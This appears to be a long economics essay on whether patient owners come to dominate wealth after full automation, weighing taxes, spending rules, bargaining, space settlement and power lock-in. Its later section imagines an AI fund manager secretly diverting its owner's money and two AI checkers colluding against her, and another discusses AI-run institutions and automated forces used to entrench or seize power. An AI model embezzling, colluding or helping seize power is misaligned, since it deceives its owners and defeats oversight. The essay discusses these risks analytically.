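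AI trustees might have done better for both men. They could have kept records, chased debts and invested broadly at little cost. They would also have had no reason to prolong a lawsuit for the fees. They might have noticed when craftsmen stopped applying for loans, but someone would still have had to decide what Franklin would have wanted instead.

Lawmakers have already loosened the legal limits for reasons unrelated to AI. Since the 1980s many American states have abolished the rule against perpetuities or extended the permitted period to several centuries, largely to attract trust business. In 2009 Parliament removed the limit on reinvesting income for most new private trusts in England and allowed them to last 125 years, though charities still face restrictions. At 4 per cent a year, a fund would grow 135-fold over that period. A modern Thellusson could therefore legally do what Parliament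 tried to prevent in 1800, using index funds and perhaps, before long, AI trustees that don't charge hourly fees.

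## Could taxes, spending rules or seizure stop the patient from pulling ahead?

In the linear economy an owner's wealth grows at g = (r − ρ)/θ, so a government could cancel a difference in patience by lowering the more patient group's after-tax return. If one group discounts at 1 per cent a year and another at 3, an extra wealth tax of two percentage points a year on the first group would hold their shares of wealth constant. The same tax works at any return, and at any θ the groups share.

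No tax office could collect such a tax, because nobody can observe discount rates and patient people would have an incentive to act impatient. Real taxes have to fall on wealth, income, spending or inheritance. The table compares some options by whether they stop the divergence and how much they slow growth. It assumes that everyone starts equally rich, that a tenth of people discount at 1 per cent and the rest at 3 per cent, that θ is 1, and that all income comes from capital.

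| Policy | Patient tenth's eventual share of wealth (5% return) | The same (30% return) | Eventual growth (5% return) | The same (30% return) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax, or a flat tax on spending | 100% | 100% | 4% | 29% |
| Flat 20% tax on income | 100% | 100% | 3% | 23% |
| Progressive income tax | 38% | 14% | 1.2% | 21% |
| 40% inheritance tax, paid out as equal grants at birth | 31–45% | 31–45% | 2.8% | 28% |
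| Minimum spending of 3% of wealth a year | 10% | 10% | 2% | 27% |
| Maximum spending of 1% of wealth a year | 10% | 10% | 4% | 29% |

In the income tax rows, the government spends the money on public services. The inheritance row is based on 30-year generations and no change in how people save. It gives a range because the patient grow richer relative to others within each generation.

### Flat taxes

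A flat tax on income or wealth lowers everyone's return equally, so it slows the growth of all fortunes without changing the gap between them. *The Dynamics of Growth and Income Inequality under Progressive Taxation* (Koyuncu and Turnovsky, 2016) notes that with a flat tax on capital income, the most patient still end up with all the capital, however progressive the tax on wages.

A flat tax on spending does not slow growth in this model. Trammell and Patel point out that it takes the same fraction of a dollar whether the owner spends it now or in thirty years, so it gives her no reason to save less. But for the same reason, it takes the same fraction of every fortune in the long run, so it does not stop wealth from concentrating. They conclude that to stop this, the present value of an owner's future taxes has to rise as a proportion of her wealth as she gets richer.

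Paying the money back in equal sums would still help people who own nothing. Like wages in Becker's economy, the payments would always give impatient households something to live on, even if they owned no capital. If the tax took half of all spending, and people couldn't borrow against future payments, the patient tenth would eventually own all the capital but account for only 55 per cent of consumption. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* notes that the tax reduces the value of the basic income it funds, because recipients pay it too.

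This may be enough for someone who worries only about living standards. Trammell and Patel also worry about power, which they expect to follow ownership. In his 2026 interview, Patel described a version in which the government uses the revenue from a consumption tax to buy shares and gives them to everyone. Trammell thought this would be close to redistributing the shares directly. But in this model impatient people would sell their shares, so the government would have to keep buying shares back from patient people.

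There might also be little spending to tax. At a return of 30 per cent, a patient owner with a θ of 1 spends a thirtieth of her income, so taxing away half of that would raise less than 2 per cent of income. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that if autonomous AGI systems absorb a growing share of resources, taxing human consumption may not raise enough, and governments would have to tax the systems themselves. They treat setting this tax as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock, and find that the best rate depends on how much humans discount the future. In the simplest problem of this kind, with θ = 1, people who discount at 3 per cent would take 3 per cent of the stock each year. An impatient electorate would therefore tax more now and leave less to tax later.

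### Progressive taxes

*Progressive taxation and income inequality in dynamic competitive equilibrium* (Sarte 1997) showed that a progressive income tax can keep impatient households from losing everything. As a patient household gets richer, it pays a higher rate on each extra dollar, so its after-tax return falls. The household stops pulling ahead once the extra tax offsets its extra patience. *Growth Effects of Progressive Taxes* (Li and Sarte 2001) found the same in a linear growth model.

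The tax becomes more powerful as returns rise. When capital earns 5 per cent, the two groups' marginal tax rates must differ by 40 percentage points to cancel a two-point gap in their discount rates, since 40 per cent of 5 is 2. When capital earns 30 per cent, a difference of 7 points is enough. That is why the patient tenth's share in the table falls from 38 to 14 per cent. With a progressive wealth tax, the rates must differ by two points whatever the return.

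Koyuncu and Turnovsky simulated an economy resembling a typical rich country, with two equally large groups that discount the future at 4.2 and 3.2 per cent. Members of the less patient group initially own 15 per cent as much capital as the average person. If the government makes the income tax 50 per cent more progressive, that figure eventually rises to about 48 per cent, but growth falls from 2.01 to 1.67 per cent a year. The government could avoid the loss of growth by also cutting the tax rate on an average income from 11.5 to about 9.1 per cent. Inequality would then fall by less, but still significantly.

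They also prove that if everyone is equally patient, a progressive tax eventually makes everyone equally rich. So if the nine founders of AI companies in the second section were as patient as everyone else, a progressive tax would eliminate their whole lead, though perhaps very slowly, whereas a flat tax would let them keep their 90 per cent for good.

These results depend on tax rates that keep rising with income. The table uses the first tax schedule in Koyuncu and Turnovsky's simulation. By their formula, the marginal rate would reach 100% at about 8.5 times the average income, and today's billionaires earn far more than that. Actual tax rates usually stop rising at a top bracket. Everyone above that point faces the same marginal rate, so the most patient of the very rich would still pull ahead. Li and Sarte also set each household's rate by its income relative to the average. If a government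 fixed its brackets in dollars instead, growth would eventually lift everyone into the top one. Sarte also found that income inequality can sometimes rise as taxes become more progressive.

Trammell and Patel accept that taxing capital would do more economic damage under full automation than it does now. When growth comes from accumulating machines, any fall in saving lowers the growth rate itself. With the ideal tax of two points on the patient and a return of 5 per cent, the economy after a century would be almost 40 per cent smaller than without the tax. The whole difference would come out of patient people's fortunes, so impatient people would own exactly as much as they would have otherwise. The government would also have had 2 per cent of those fortunes to spend every year.

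Evidence from today's economies gives little idea of how much taxes would slow growth after advanced AI. Li and Sarte quote the economists William Easterly and Sergio Rebelo, who called the evidence that taxes affect growth "disturbingly fragile". Koyuncu and Turnovsky's model implies that raising the average marginal tax rate by one percentage point lowers long-run growth by 0.07 points, while the estimate from a study they cite of 25 industrialised countries is 0.034 points. Growth in those countries depends heavily on better technology and skills, so a tax that reduces saving slows growth less than it would in a linear economy.

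### Inheritances, land and spending rules

Trammell and Patel think a tax on large inheritances would do less to discourage saving than other taxes on capital, because people care less about money they leave behind than about money they will spend. They would combine it with subsidies for small inheritances, perhaps starting with a "baby bonus" for every newborn.

Even a flat inheritance tax can keep ownership spread out if the government pays out the revenue as equal grants at birth. Yearly payments don't do this because impatient people can spend each one as it comes, whereas a newborn with no other income has to make the grant last a lifetime. But the tax is collected only when people die, so foundations would escape it altogether. If people lived for 300 years, the tax in the table would cut the patient tenth's share to 64 per cent once per lifetime, and the patient would own nearly everything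 again long before the tax was next collected.

A tax on land and other natural resources doesn't slow growth or drive capital abroad, since owners can't produce less land or move it. But it can't take more than the roughly 5 per cent of the world's income that the resources earn, or nobody would want to own them. If governments shared all of that equally and the patient tenth owned everything else, the other nine tenths would receive 4.5 per cent of income. In an economy 100 times as large per person as today's, each of them would get five times today's average income. So resource taxes could prevent poverty in a very rich world long before they could limit inequality. Trammell and Patel expect the resource share to approach 100 per cent once solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but that may be a long way off.

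Governments could also make people spend. Trammell and Patel suggest a minimum spending requirement for individuals, like the one American foundations already face. This would amount to a 100 per cent tax on saving above some limit, though politicians wouldn't have to call it a tax.

The minimum spending rate needed to stop the patient from pulling ahead depends on the curvature, θ. With a θ of 1, the impatient group spends 3 per cent of its wealth a year at any return, so a 3 per cent minimum is enough. With a θ of 2 and a return of 30 per cent, the impatient spend 16.5 per cent and the patient 15.5, so the minimum would have to be 16.5. Trammell and Patel say that the foundations' 5 per cent rule would be almost meaningless at such high returns. That is right if owners have a θ of 2, but if θ is 1, a foundation that pays out 5 per cent steadily falls behind a patient family that spends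 1 per cent.

A minimum spending rule would also be easy to evade. Trammell and Patel mention that owners might meet it by spending on things close to investment, such as research and development. Officials would have to decide whether a laboratory, a private island or a gift to a relative counts as consumption.

They think a maximum on spending might be needed too, to keep people from using up assets that they and their heirs must live on forever. In the table, a maximum does best on both tests because it makes the impatient save more instead of making the patient save less. But it forces everyone to save like the most patient people in the economy, and it does nothing for those who start with no wealth.

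None of these rules deals directly with the higher returns that large investors may earn. Suppose capital earned small investors 30 per cent and large ones 33, and the large ones were also two points more patient. If small investors were untaxed, large investors would need to face a marginal income tax rate of about 15 per cent to keep them from pulling ahead. Trammell and Patel also suggest narrowing the gap in returns by helping small investors pool their money and making it easier for fast-growing firms to go public.

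### Who escapes the tax, and who pays it

The table assumes that owners can't move their capital to another country. Today they can move it only slowly, because most equipment stays where it is until it wears out. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. When one raises its tax, she puts all new investment in the other. If capital earns 5 per cent and hardly wears out, it takes her about eight years to have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one. At a return of 30 per cent it takes about a year and a half, and at 100 per cent about seven months.

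Faster wear and tear has the same effect. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the chips used for AI lose 30 per cent of their value each year. At that rate, the investor would need only one year even with a 5 per cent return after wear and tear, because she would have to replace so much of her equipment.

Automation would also give her more places to put her capital. A factory without workers could operate in an empty desert, in international waters or in space. Countries can still punish tax havens at little cost to themselves, because havens have small economies. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30 per cent tax on payments to banks that failed to report American customers. But if a haven attracted enough self-replicating capital, it could outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it. At a 30 per cent return, the table gives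 growth rates of 29 per cent for patient owners in an untaxed haven and 21 per cent for everyone else under a progressive tax. At those rates, a haven that began with 1 per cent of the world's capital would have as much as the rest of the world after about 60 years, even if no foreign money moved there.

Trammell and Patel therefore think a capital tax would have to be global, and they expect agreement on one to be harder to reach than it is today. Their main hope is that AI could detect cheating quickly and make threats of punishment believable.

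Albrecht argues that even a global tax on capital would have a serious flaw, because it would lower wages while people still earn them. Owners couldn't avoid the tax by moving their capital to another country, but they could stop building more of it. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, capital has to become scarcer until the return before tax is high enough to provide it, and less capital means lower wages.

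The wage economy in the third section shows how large this effect could be. In that economy, the patient tenth owned all the capital at a return of 2 per cent, and everyone else earned about $56,600 a year. A 50 per cent tax on capital income would push the return before tax up to 4 per cent, and wages would eventually fall to $40,000. Even if the government shared all the revenue equally, giving each household $10,000, each impatient household would end up with $50,000, about 12 per cent less than before. Albrecht adds that taxing capital shrinks it more when machines can replace workers more easily.

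The argument loses its force once nobody depends on wages, because a capital tax would then slow growth without reducing anyone's wages. So the disagreement is largely about timing, since Albrecht describes the decades before full automation and Trammell and Patel describe the period after it. A consumption tax avoids the problem Albrecht raises because it doesn't change the return savers need. *Redistributive Policies* likewise predicts that consumption taxes will be useful during the transition, and that capital taxes will become necessary if AI later uses up much of what the economy produces. Governments that followed this order would start taxing capital only after several decades in which nothing had stopped patient owners from pulling ahead.

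### The threat of seizure

Patel worries that no country could keep a wealth tax at half a per cent. The American income tax started low and now takes around 40 per cent of top earners' extra income. Investors who expect a wealth tax to rise in the same way have reason to invest less today, and in the extreme case they may expect to lose everything.

A yearly risk of total confiscation acts like a higher discount rate, just as a risk of death does. If every owner faces the same risk, they all spend more and the patient still pull ahead. In Albrecht's example, AI equipment has to yield 33 per cent before anyone will build more. A 2 per cent risk of confiscation would raise that threshold to 35 per cent, so the economy would have less capital without becoming more equal.

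If the risk of seizure rises with wealth, however, it works like a progressive tax. Even if nothing is seized from her, a patient owner stops gaining on an impatient one once her fortune is large enough to add two percentage points to her yearly risk. For patient owners as a group, one extra point is enough, because the added risk leads them to spend more, which slows the growth of their wealth by one point a year, and seizures take another 1 per cent of it.

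Rulers seized monasteries for their wealth, but being well known could also invite seizure. Trammell told Patel he hoped that no populist would expropriate "some particular company that everyone happens to know about". An owner could respond by keeping her name out of the news or dividing her fortune among relatives. Trammell and Patel advise investors who fear a tax or other shock in one country to prefer capital they can move.

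The threat of partial seizure needn't discourage saving. With a θ of 1, an owner who expects to lose half her fortune someday doesn't change how much she spends, and with a higher θ she saves more to protect herself. A government that took half of patient people's fortunes every 35 years would cancel the effect of a two-point gap in discount rates. But to avoid discouraging saving, it would have to convince owners that it would never take the rest.

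### If redistribution works, who gains?

If governments did permanently limit how much richer the highest earners could be than the typical person, patience would no longer raise people's relative income once they reached the limit. A group at the limit could then gain a larger share of the world's income only by having more members. Trammell and Patel observe that the future might then belong to the people with the highest birthrates.

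The baby bonus that keeps ownership spread out would also reward families for growing, so large families would gain even more directly than they do today. Parents now divide the money, time and schooling they can give among their children, so each additional child tends to earn and inherit less. If every child instead received a grant or an equal share of the income from capital, another child would cost the family little and bring in as much as the first.

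Birthrates can shift shares of the population almost as fast as patience can shift shares of wealth. Suppose a tenth of couples have three children each and the rest have two, generations are 30 years apart, and children grow up to have as many children as their parents did. The larger families' descendants would make up half the population after about 160 years. A patient group with a two-point advantage would take 110 years to go from 10 to 50 per cent of all wealth. If the larger families had four children each, their descendants would reach half the population in 95 years. Without redistribution, those descendants would be numerous but poor. Under a strict limit on inequality, they would also receive about half of the income. Trammell and Patel leave open whether that would be better than a world owned by the most patient.

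## When does greater wealth fail to bring greater power?

In a linear economy, patient owners end up with most of the wealth because nobody can take their savings and the savings keep growing. If either condition fails, a large fortune may give its owner little say in how people use the world's resources. Patience can also increase or reduce a person's power without changing anyone's wealth. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below use a patient party who discounts at 2 per cent a year and an impatient one who discounts at 4 per cent.

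### Bargaining

Patience helps directly when two parties have to agree. In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed two people who take turns proposing how to split a prize. If one rejects an offer, both have to wait for the next round, and the less patient person loses more by waiting.

Suppose they take turns making one offer a year. Each will accept any share worth at least as much today as what they could get by refusing and making the next offer. When the patient party goes first, she keeps 67.1 per cent and offers him 32.9. He could keep 34.2 per cent if he waited a year and made his own offer, but that is worth only 32.9 to him now, so he accepts. When he goes first, she gets 65.8 per cent. As offers become more frequent, it matters less who goes first, and each party's share approaches the other's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates. The patient party's share therefore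 approaches 4/(2 + 4), or two thirds.

In the model, she gets two thirds even if she owns nothing else. But real people often need wealth in order to wait. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that an employer could live for a year or two on what he already had, while few workmen could last a month without a job. A worker with a discount rate of zero still has to take the first offer if she can't otherwise buy food next week.

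The effect of patience also depends on the prize. If the parties are bargaining over a sum of money, and both can borrow and lend at 5 per cent, a year's delay costs each of them 5 per cent of it, whatever their own discount rates, so they would split it equally. Patience should matter more when they bargain over something they can't borrow against, such as a border, a constitution or control of an AI system.

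Patience also loses much of its value if the prize may not last. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that the prize disappears, perhaps because a third party takes it. Both parties then behave as though their discount rates were 12 and 14 per cent, and the patient party's share falls from 67 to 54 per cent. If advanced AI made the world change very quickly, waiting could become risky for everyone, and patient negotiators would gain little from their patience.

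### Resources that anyone can use

When two parties draw on a stock that neither owns, such as two countries fishing the same sea, the impatient one gets more of it. If both have a θ of 1 and decide how much to take by looking only at how much is left, each takes a share of the stock equal to its discount rate every year. With a rate of 2 per cent for the patient party and 4 per cent for the impatient one, the impatient party permanently gets two thirds of everything they use.

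If the patient party leaves an extra 1 per cent of the stock alone, she can take 1 per cent more in every future year. With a θ of 1, a 1 per cent rise in spending is worth the same to her at any level of spending, so at a discount rate of 2 per cent, the whole series is worth as much as a 50 per cent rise this year. Taking that 1 per cent of the stock now would raise this year's spending by 50 per cent only if she was already spending 2 per cent of the stock, so at that rate she gains nothing by taking more or less. The share the other party takes doesn't affect this calculation because it shrinks the future stock by the same proportion whatever she does.

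If the stock grows by 5 per cent a year before anyone uses it, it will shrink by 1 per cent a year under this arrangement. It would grow by 3 per cent if the patient party owned it alone, and by 1 per cent if the impatient party did.

Both parties would be better off if they divided the stock and each kept to their own part. The impatient party would accept any share above 61 per cent, and the patient party any share above 13.5 per cent. If the patient party took 14 per cent, her part would grow two percentage points a year faster than his, and she would own half of the total after about 90 years. Secure property therefore turns her patience from a handicap into an advantage, so she has good reason to give up a large share of the stock to get it.

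They might also protect the stock without dividing it, if each took less on condition that the other did too. That requires each to see what the other takes and to punish cheating.

Private savings that other people can steal resemble a shared stock. That may be why, as Hanson suggests on Overcoming Bias, lasting groups have traditionally put resources into war, large families, prestige and winning converts instead. A patient group could gain a lot of influence over the future in these ways without becoming rich.

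### Races to settle space

The largest resource without an owner may be the rest of the universe. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models colonists who land at a star, build up resources and then launch ships towards other stars. The first to reach a star gets it. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an unsettled star, because it is hard to see how anyone could police ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

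The first colonists may want many different things, but after enough generations, the settlers at the front will all descend from those who did whatever moved them outwards fastest. Colonies at the front lose ships as fast as they can build them, and on average only one of all the ships launched from a star survives to settle another. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and mostly leaves the slow-burning trunks.

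This race rewards speed rather than impatience. Hanson's colonists have unlimited patience for investments whose returns keep up with the moving front, but they discount anything that falls behind it. They also invest at home first, and launch only when growth at their own star starts to slow. Suppose two owners are equally patient, both with a discount rate of zero, but one wants to enjoy her star for a billion years while the other wants to reach as many stars as possible. The first will get less territory.

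Slower settlers could still use what the first wave left. Hanson allows for later waves that live on resources that grow too slowly to interest the first settlers. A wave with 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would have reached about half as much space, because volume increases with the cube of distance.

Hanson's result depends on having enough generations for selection to work. *Space races* considers settlers who cross very long distances in one trip, and so have few generations, and suggests that competition among them might lead to different strategies. The speed of light also limits how much a racer can gain. A civilisation that expands at 99 per cent of its rival's speed will reach 97 per cent as much volume in the same time, if the rival doesn't block its way.

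Coordination could prevent the race. In a later essay, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argues that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. If they agreed on how to divide space before anyone left, and could enforce the agreement, each owner could develop her part at her own pace, and patience would be an advantage again.

### Funders who want the same thing

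When two funders share a goal, the patient one can end up with all the money while the impatient one decides much of what happens. As the second section explained, in the simplest equilibrium of Trammell's model, the impatient funder pays for everything until she runs out of money, and then the patient one takes over the funding.

Suppose each funder has $100 million and a θ of 1. If the impatient funder were alone, she would start by spending $4 million a year. Because she knows the patient funder will pay later, she starts at $7.3 million instead. Her fund runs out after about 20 years, leaving him with all the remaining money. But her early spending is close to the $8 million a year she would choose if she controlled both funds, and far above the $4 million he would choose.

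On the day the impatient funder's money runs out, total spending drops by 39 per cent. From then on, it stays about a quarter lower than it would have been if the patient funder had controlled both funds from the start. His threatening to withhold his own money later can't stop her from overspending, because he will want to fund the project when the time comes. Trammell calls this a first-mover advantage for the impatient. If both funders had to commit to a spending schedule at the same moment, her fund would last 27 years and she would start by spending only $6 million a year.

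The two parties can do better by cooperating. Trammell proves that any arrangement both prefer to the uncooperative outcome can also be an equilibrium, because each can threaten to go back to the uncooperative plan if the other breaks the deal.

A small patient donor depends heavily on being free to wait. Suppose impatient donors hold 99 per cent of the money for a cause and always spend 4 per cent of it a year, while a patient donor holds the remaining 1 per cent. By Trammell's formulas, the patient donor does best to give nothing for about 115 years, until the others' spending has fallen well below what he thinks the cause needs. If the law made him spend 2 per cent a year from the start, which is the rate he would choose if he were the only donor, he would lose as much as if the government took 90 per cent of his fund and left him free to wait.

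Trammell proves that this loss approaches 100 per cent as the patient donor's share of the money shrinks. An upper limit on spending never harms an impatient donor that much. The result is relevant to a bill that the American senators Angus King and Charles Grassley introduced in 2021. It would have required payouts from donor-advised funds, accounts in which people set aside money for later giving. These funds held almost $150 billion, and critics described their slow payouts as hoarding. In Trammell's model, a patient donor should pay out slowly when others spend too fast. But the loss is this large only if the donors want the same thing and the patient one can trust his successors for a century.

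### When growth ends

Patience increases an owner's wealth in a linear economy because saved resources multiply. Suppose instead that growth has ended, and two owners hold equal amounts of a resource that can be used only once, such as fuel. With a θ of 1, the patient owner uses up 2 per cent of her remaining stock each year, and the impatient owner 4 per cent.

| Years since growth ended | Patient owner's share of what is left | Amount left, as a share of the original | Patient owner's share of everything used so far |
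|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 62% | 49% | 38% |
| 50 | 73% | 25% | 42% |
| 100 | 88% | 8% | 47% |
| 200 | 98% | 0.9% | 49.5% |

After 200 years, the patient owner has 98 per cent of the remaining fuel, but less than 1 per cent of the original amount remains. Over all time, each owner uses exactly what she started with, so patience changes when she uses her fuel but can't increase the total.

This makes the distribution of wealth when growth ends very important. In the second section's main example, the patient group starts with 10 per cent of all wealth and has only 34 per cent by the time a 30 per cent return has multiplied the impatient group's fortune a billionfold. If growth stopped then and only exhaustible resources were left, the patient group would get 34 per cent of everything people used afterwards. It would still eventually own nearly all the remaining wealth, but only after people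 had used up most of the resources.

The result changes if the resource provides a steady income, as land and sunlight do. Impatient owners would then sell their claims to patient ones so that they could spend more early on. If two groups began with equal claims to a constant flow of energy, the patient group would be using about 96 per cent of it after 200 years, and its share would keep rising. If the energy came from a star that shines for billions of years, the patient group would use almost all the energy the star ever produced. Saved fuel would also, in effect, earn a return if better technology let people get more out of each unit later.

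### If power is settled early

Patience could matter little if the distribution of power were locked in soon after full automation. In the same example, the patient group would have 12 per cent of all wealth after ten years and 17 per cent after thirty. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain how AI-run institutions could make a distribution of power last.

An institution's founders would first need to preserve their aims in detail. A written charter can't cover questions its writers didn't foresee, but a stored AI system that had learned the founders' views, or a digital copy of a founder's mind, could answer many of them. By keeping copies of either in many places and comparing them, the institution could correct errors for millions of years.

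It would also need staff who kept to those aims. AI systems might change as they learned, just as people do. For an important decision, the institution could therefore start up a fresh copy with the original values and tell it only what it needed to know. It could also consult many copies and follow the majority.

Finally, it would have to defend itself by stopping its opponents from building powerful weapons, creating a rival institution or escaping into space. If it already dominated the world, it could build enough loyal AI systems to outnumber all its opponents and watch them closely.

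Past leaders could not ensure that their successors would share their goals or that their forces would stay loyal. Some coups succeeded because soldiers or police launched them, or did not stop them when they could have. Finnveden and colleagues point out that automated forces loyal to the regime would remove this danger. Automated forces would also remove a check on anyone trying to seize power, who would no longer have to persuade thousands of soldiers. Davidson warned Gultasli in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* that AI may transform the foundations of democracy and sovereignty. Someone who took power with automated forces would need to control the right systems at the right time. That person might have neither wealth nor patience, but could then decide who kept their wealth.

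Lock-in could also come peacefully, through law. Suppose every country agreed to give each living person an equal share of the resources in space. If people could sell their shares, ownership would still shift from the impatient to the patient. To prevent this, the agreement would also have to ban selling shares or borrowing against them.

Finnveden and colleagues give a reason why even impatient people might want a very stable order. An owner who discounts at 3 per cent gives her position in a century about a twentieth of the weight she gives her position today. But if AI sped up technology and politics, she might live through what would once have been centuries of wars and upheavals. To stay safe for her own lifetime, she would need institutions far more stable than today's, and making them last much longer might take little extra effort. A regime could also begin with enough stability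 for a few decades and use that time to arrange for more.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident that a regime could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could stop all growth and technical progress if those threatened its values. They are less sure about trillions of years, partly because the regime might meet alien civilisations. They don't claim that lock-in is likely, and say that perhaps almost nobody would want to create an institution that they couldn't later change. In arguing that lock-in is possible, they also assume that developers learn to give AI systems the aims they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

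### A country that outgrows the rest

A state might also gain overwhelming power by growing faster than the others for a few years, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Davidson examined this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025).

He first argues that growth may speed up after AGI. Two countries that both grow at a constant 5 per cent keep their relative sizes, but if growth accelerates, the country slightly ahead keeps increasing its relative lead.

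Suppose two countries follow the same growth path, with one a year ahead. Each economy first doubles in four years, and every later doubling takes half as long as the one before. When the follower begins its first doubling, the leader is only 19 per cent larger. Just under seven years later, the leader has doubled ten times and the follower almost three times. The leader is then about 129 times as large and produces over 99 per cent of their joint output. A gap of two percentage points in discount rates would take more than 230 years to widen the lead that much. The example is artificial because physical limits would stop a real economy from doubling ever faster, but a short period of acceleration could still produce a large lead.

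Davidson concludes in Forethought's newsletter that the leader could eventually produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output, but only if it tried hard to do so. Some governments want to lead. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, and describes American policy as laying the groundwork for "American AI dominance". But a government that wants to lead won't necessarily try to outgrow everyone else combined.

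Other countries would also have to let one country outgrow them. Davidson sets aside military intervention. In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one commenter thinks even a small nation could do it with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. But rivals would have a strong reason to intervene before the country became unbeatable.

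An early lead also might not last. RAND describes two views. On one, rivals can invest and copy the leader's methods, so the lead eventually disappears, as it has with earlier technologies. On the other, AGI may differ enough from those technologies for the leader to entrench itself permanently. In the example above, the follower loses ground because it always stays a year behind. If it could copy the leader's technology within a month, it would fall behind much later, and the two might reach physical limits before the gap grew large.

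Foreigners could benefit from the leading country's growth by buying shares in its companies beforehand. A patient investor abroad might then become extremely rich on paper. But her fortune would consist of claims on factories in a country whose government she couldn't influence and whose army nobody could defeat, so she would keep it only as long as that government allowed.

### Owners who lose control of their capital

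Owners may also lose control to the AI systems that manage their property. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge says he doesn't think owning the capital would be enough to keep humans in charge of an automated economy. Some people expect that it would, with humans living off their capital much as landlords live on rent. Millidge accepts that this could happen, and considers it perhaps the closest thing to a good outcome from a purely human point of view.

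Property owners have lost economic and political standing in the past without having their property taken. Trammell and Patel note that the Industrial Revolution shifted wealth, and eventually political power, from landowning aristocrats to a middle class that valued thrift, hard work and experimentation. The aristocrats could keep their land, but land became a smaller part of the economy.

An AI manager could also take a little of the fund for itself. Suppose an owner discounts at 1 per cent, has a θ of 1 and gives her fortune to an AI system that secretly diverts 1 per cent of it each year into its own account. If the system spends nothing and earns the same return as she does, it will have as much as she does after about 55 years, whatever the return. Human managers often charge similar fees, but they spend much of the money. To notice the loss, the owner would have to understand what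 a far more capable investor was doing. She could have a second AI system check the first, but that would help only if the two didn't cooperate against her.

Patience offers no protection here and may even increase the danger, because a patient owner has to trust her managers for longer. If she plans for three centuries instead of spending her money within ten years, she also has to trust every later version of them.

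Even perfectly loyal AI managers could leave most owners with little power. The LessWrong post *If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate* describes a scenario in which everyone tells an equally capable AI to earn the highest possible return. The AI systems all find similar opportunities, and those that get slightly ahead have more to invest in the next one. Since they can copy themselves, their companies don't become slow or badly run as they grow. Eventually one conglomerate owns everything worth owning. Everyone who invested is a shareholder, but those whose AI was lucky at the start own vastly more than the rest.

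The post treats this as a market working perfectly. One commenter thinks the small shareholders would probably lose everything in the long run, because large shareholders could change the law in their own favour, charge monopoly prices or use force. If so, a small shareholder's wealth would be safe only while the gap between rich and poor shareholders stayed modest, and a patient one might not keep her property for the centuries she needed to catch up. The argument assumes that no government would break up the conglomerate or protect minority shareholders, though many governments do such things today.

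### Could political power stay widely shared?

If the public kept political power, it could limit what the richest owners did, however much they owned. Some scholars doubt that the public could keep it. In Trammell and Patel's summary, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that democracy spread because industry gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise. The AI researcher Ben Garfinkel has suggested that people would lose political power again once AI took away their economic power. One proposed answer is to steer technology so that production always needs human workers. Trammell and Patel think this is hopeless, because rising wages make replacing workers more profitable.

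Trammell and Patel's own reply is that power can also come from the ability to destroy. A disgruntled worker might one day be able to demand $100,000 a year from the rich by threatening to release a virus. That would be a crime today, but they regard what the law allows as a political choice, separate from what technology makes possible. They hope for a system that gives ordinary people enough power to demand a say in laws and the use of resources, but not enough to destroy the world. They compare this to physical fitness, which people used to get from their work and, when work changed, got by going to the gym. In the same way, a society could deliberately maintain the political power that people once got from being needed as workers.

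A reader's comment under Trammell and Patel's essay raises two objections. First, biological weapons kill people, so they would be a weak threat against a state that ran mostly on machines, and few people could attack data centres in orbit. Second, if the threat did work, the state would see a large, free population as a danger and would want to shrink it or control it more tightly. The reader also expects the public's other sources of influence (human officials, human soldiers, the possibility of revolt, and elections) to weaken at about the same time as workers lose their economic value.

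The first objection is strong against a state that no longer depends on people, but its leaders and the owners of its capital might still be humans whom a virus could kill. The second is harder to answer, because a government that feared its citizens could use the same AI to watch them. Trammell and Patel accept that a ruling elite with a robotic army might suppress revolutions much more easily, and they don't describe what a political equivalent of the gym would look like.

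They do think redistribution would be easier while democracy lasted, because voters would no longer need to let people keep large incomes to encourage hard work, and people tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages. A patient family might then own most of a country's capital but have no more votes than any other family of the same size. Whether it could use its money to control the government would depend on rules about campaign spending, the media and the command of automated forces. Voters would have the most leverage over those rules while the economy and the army still needed people.
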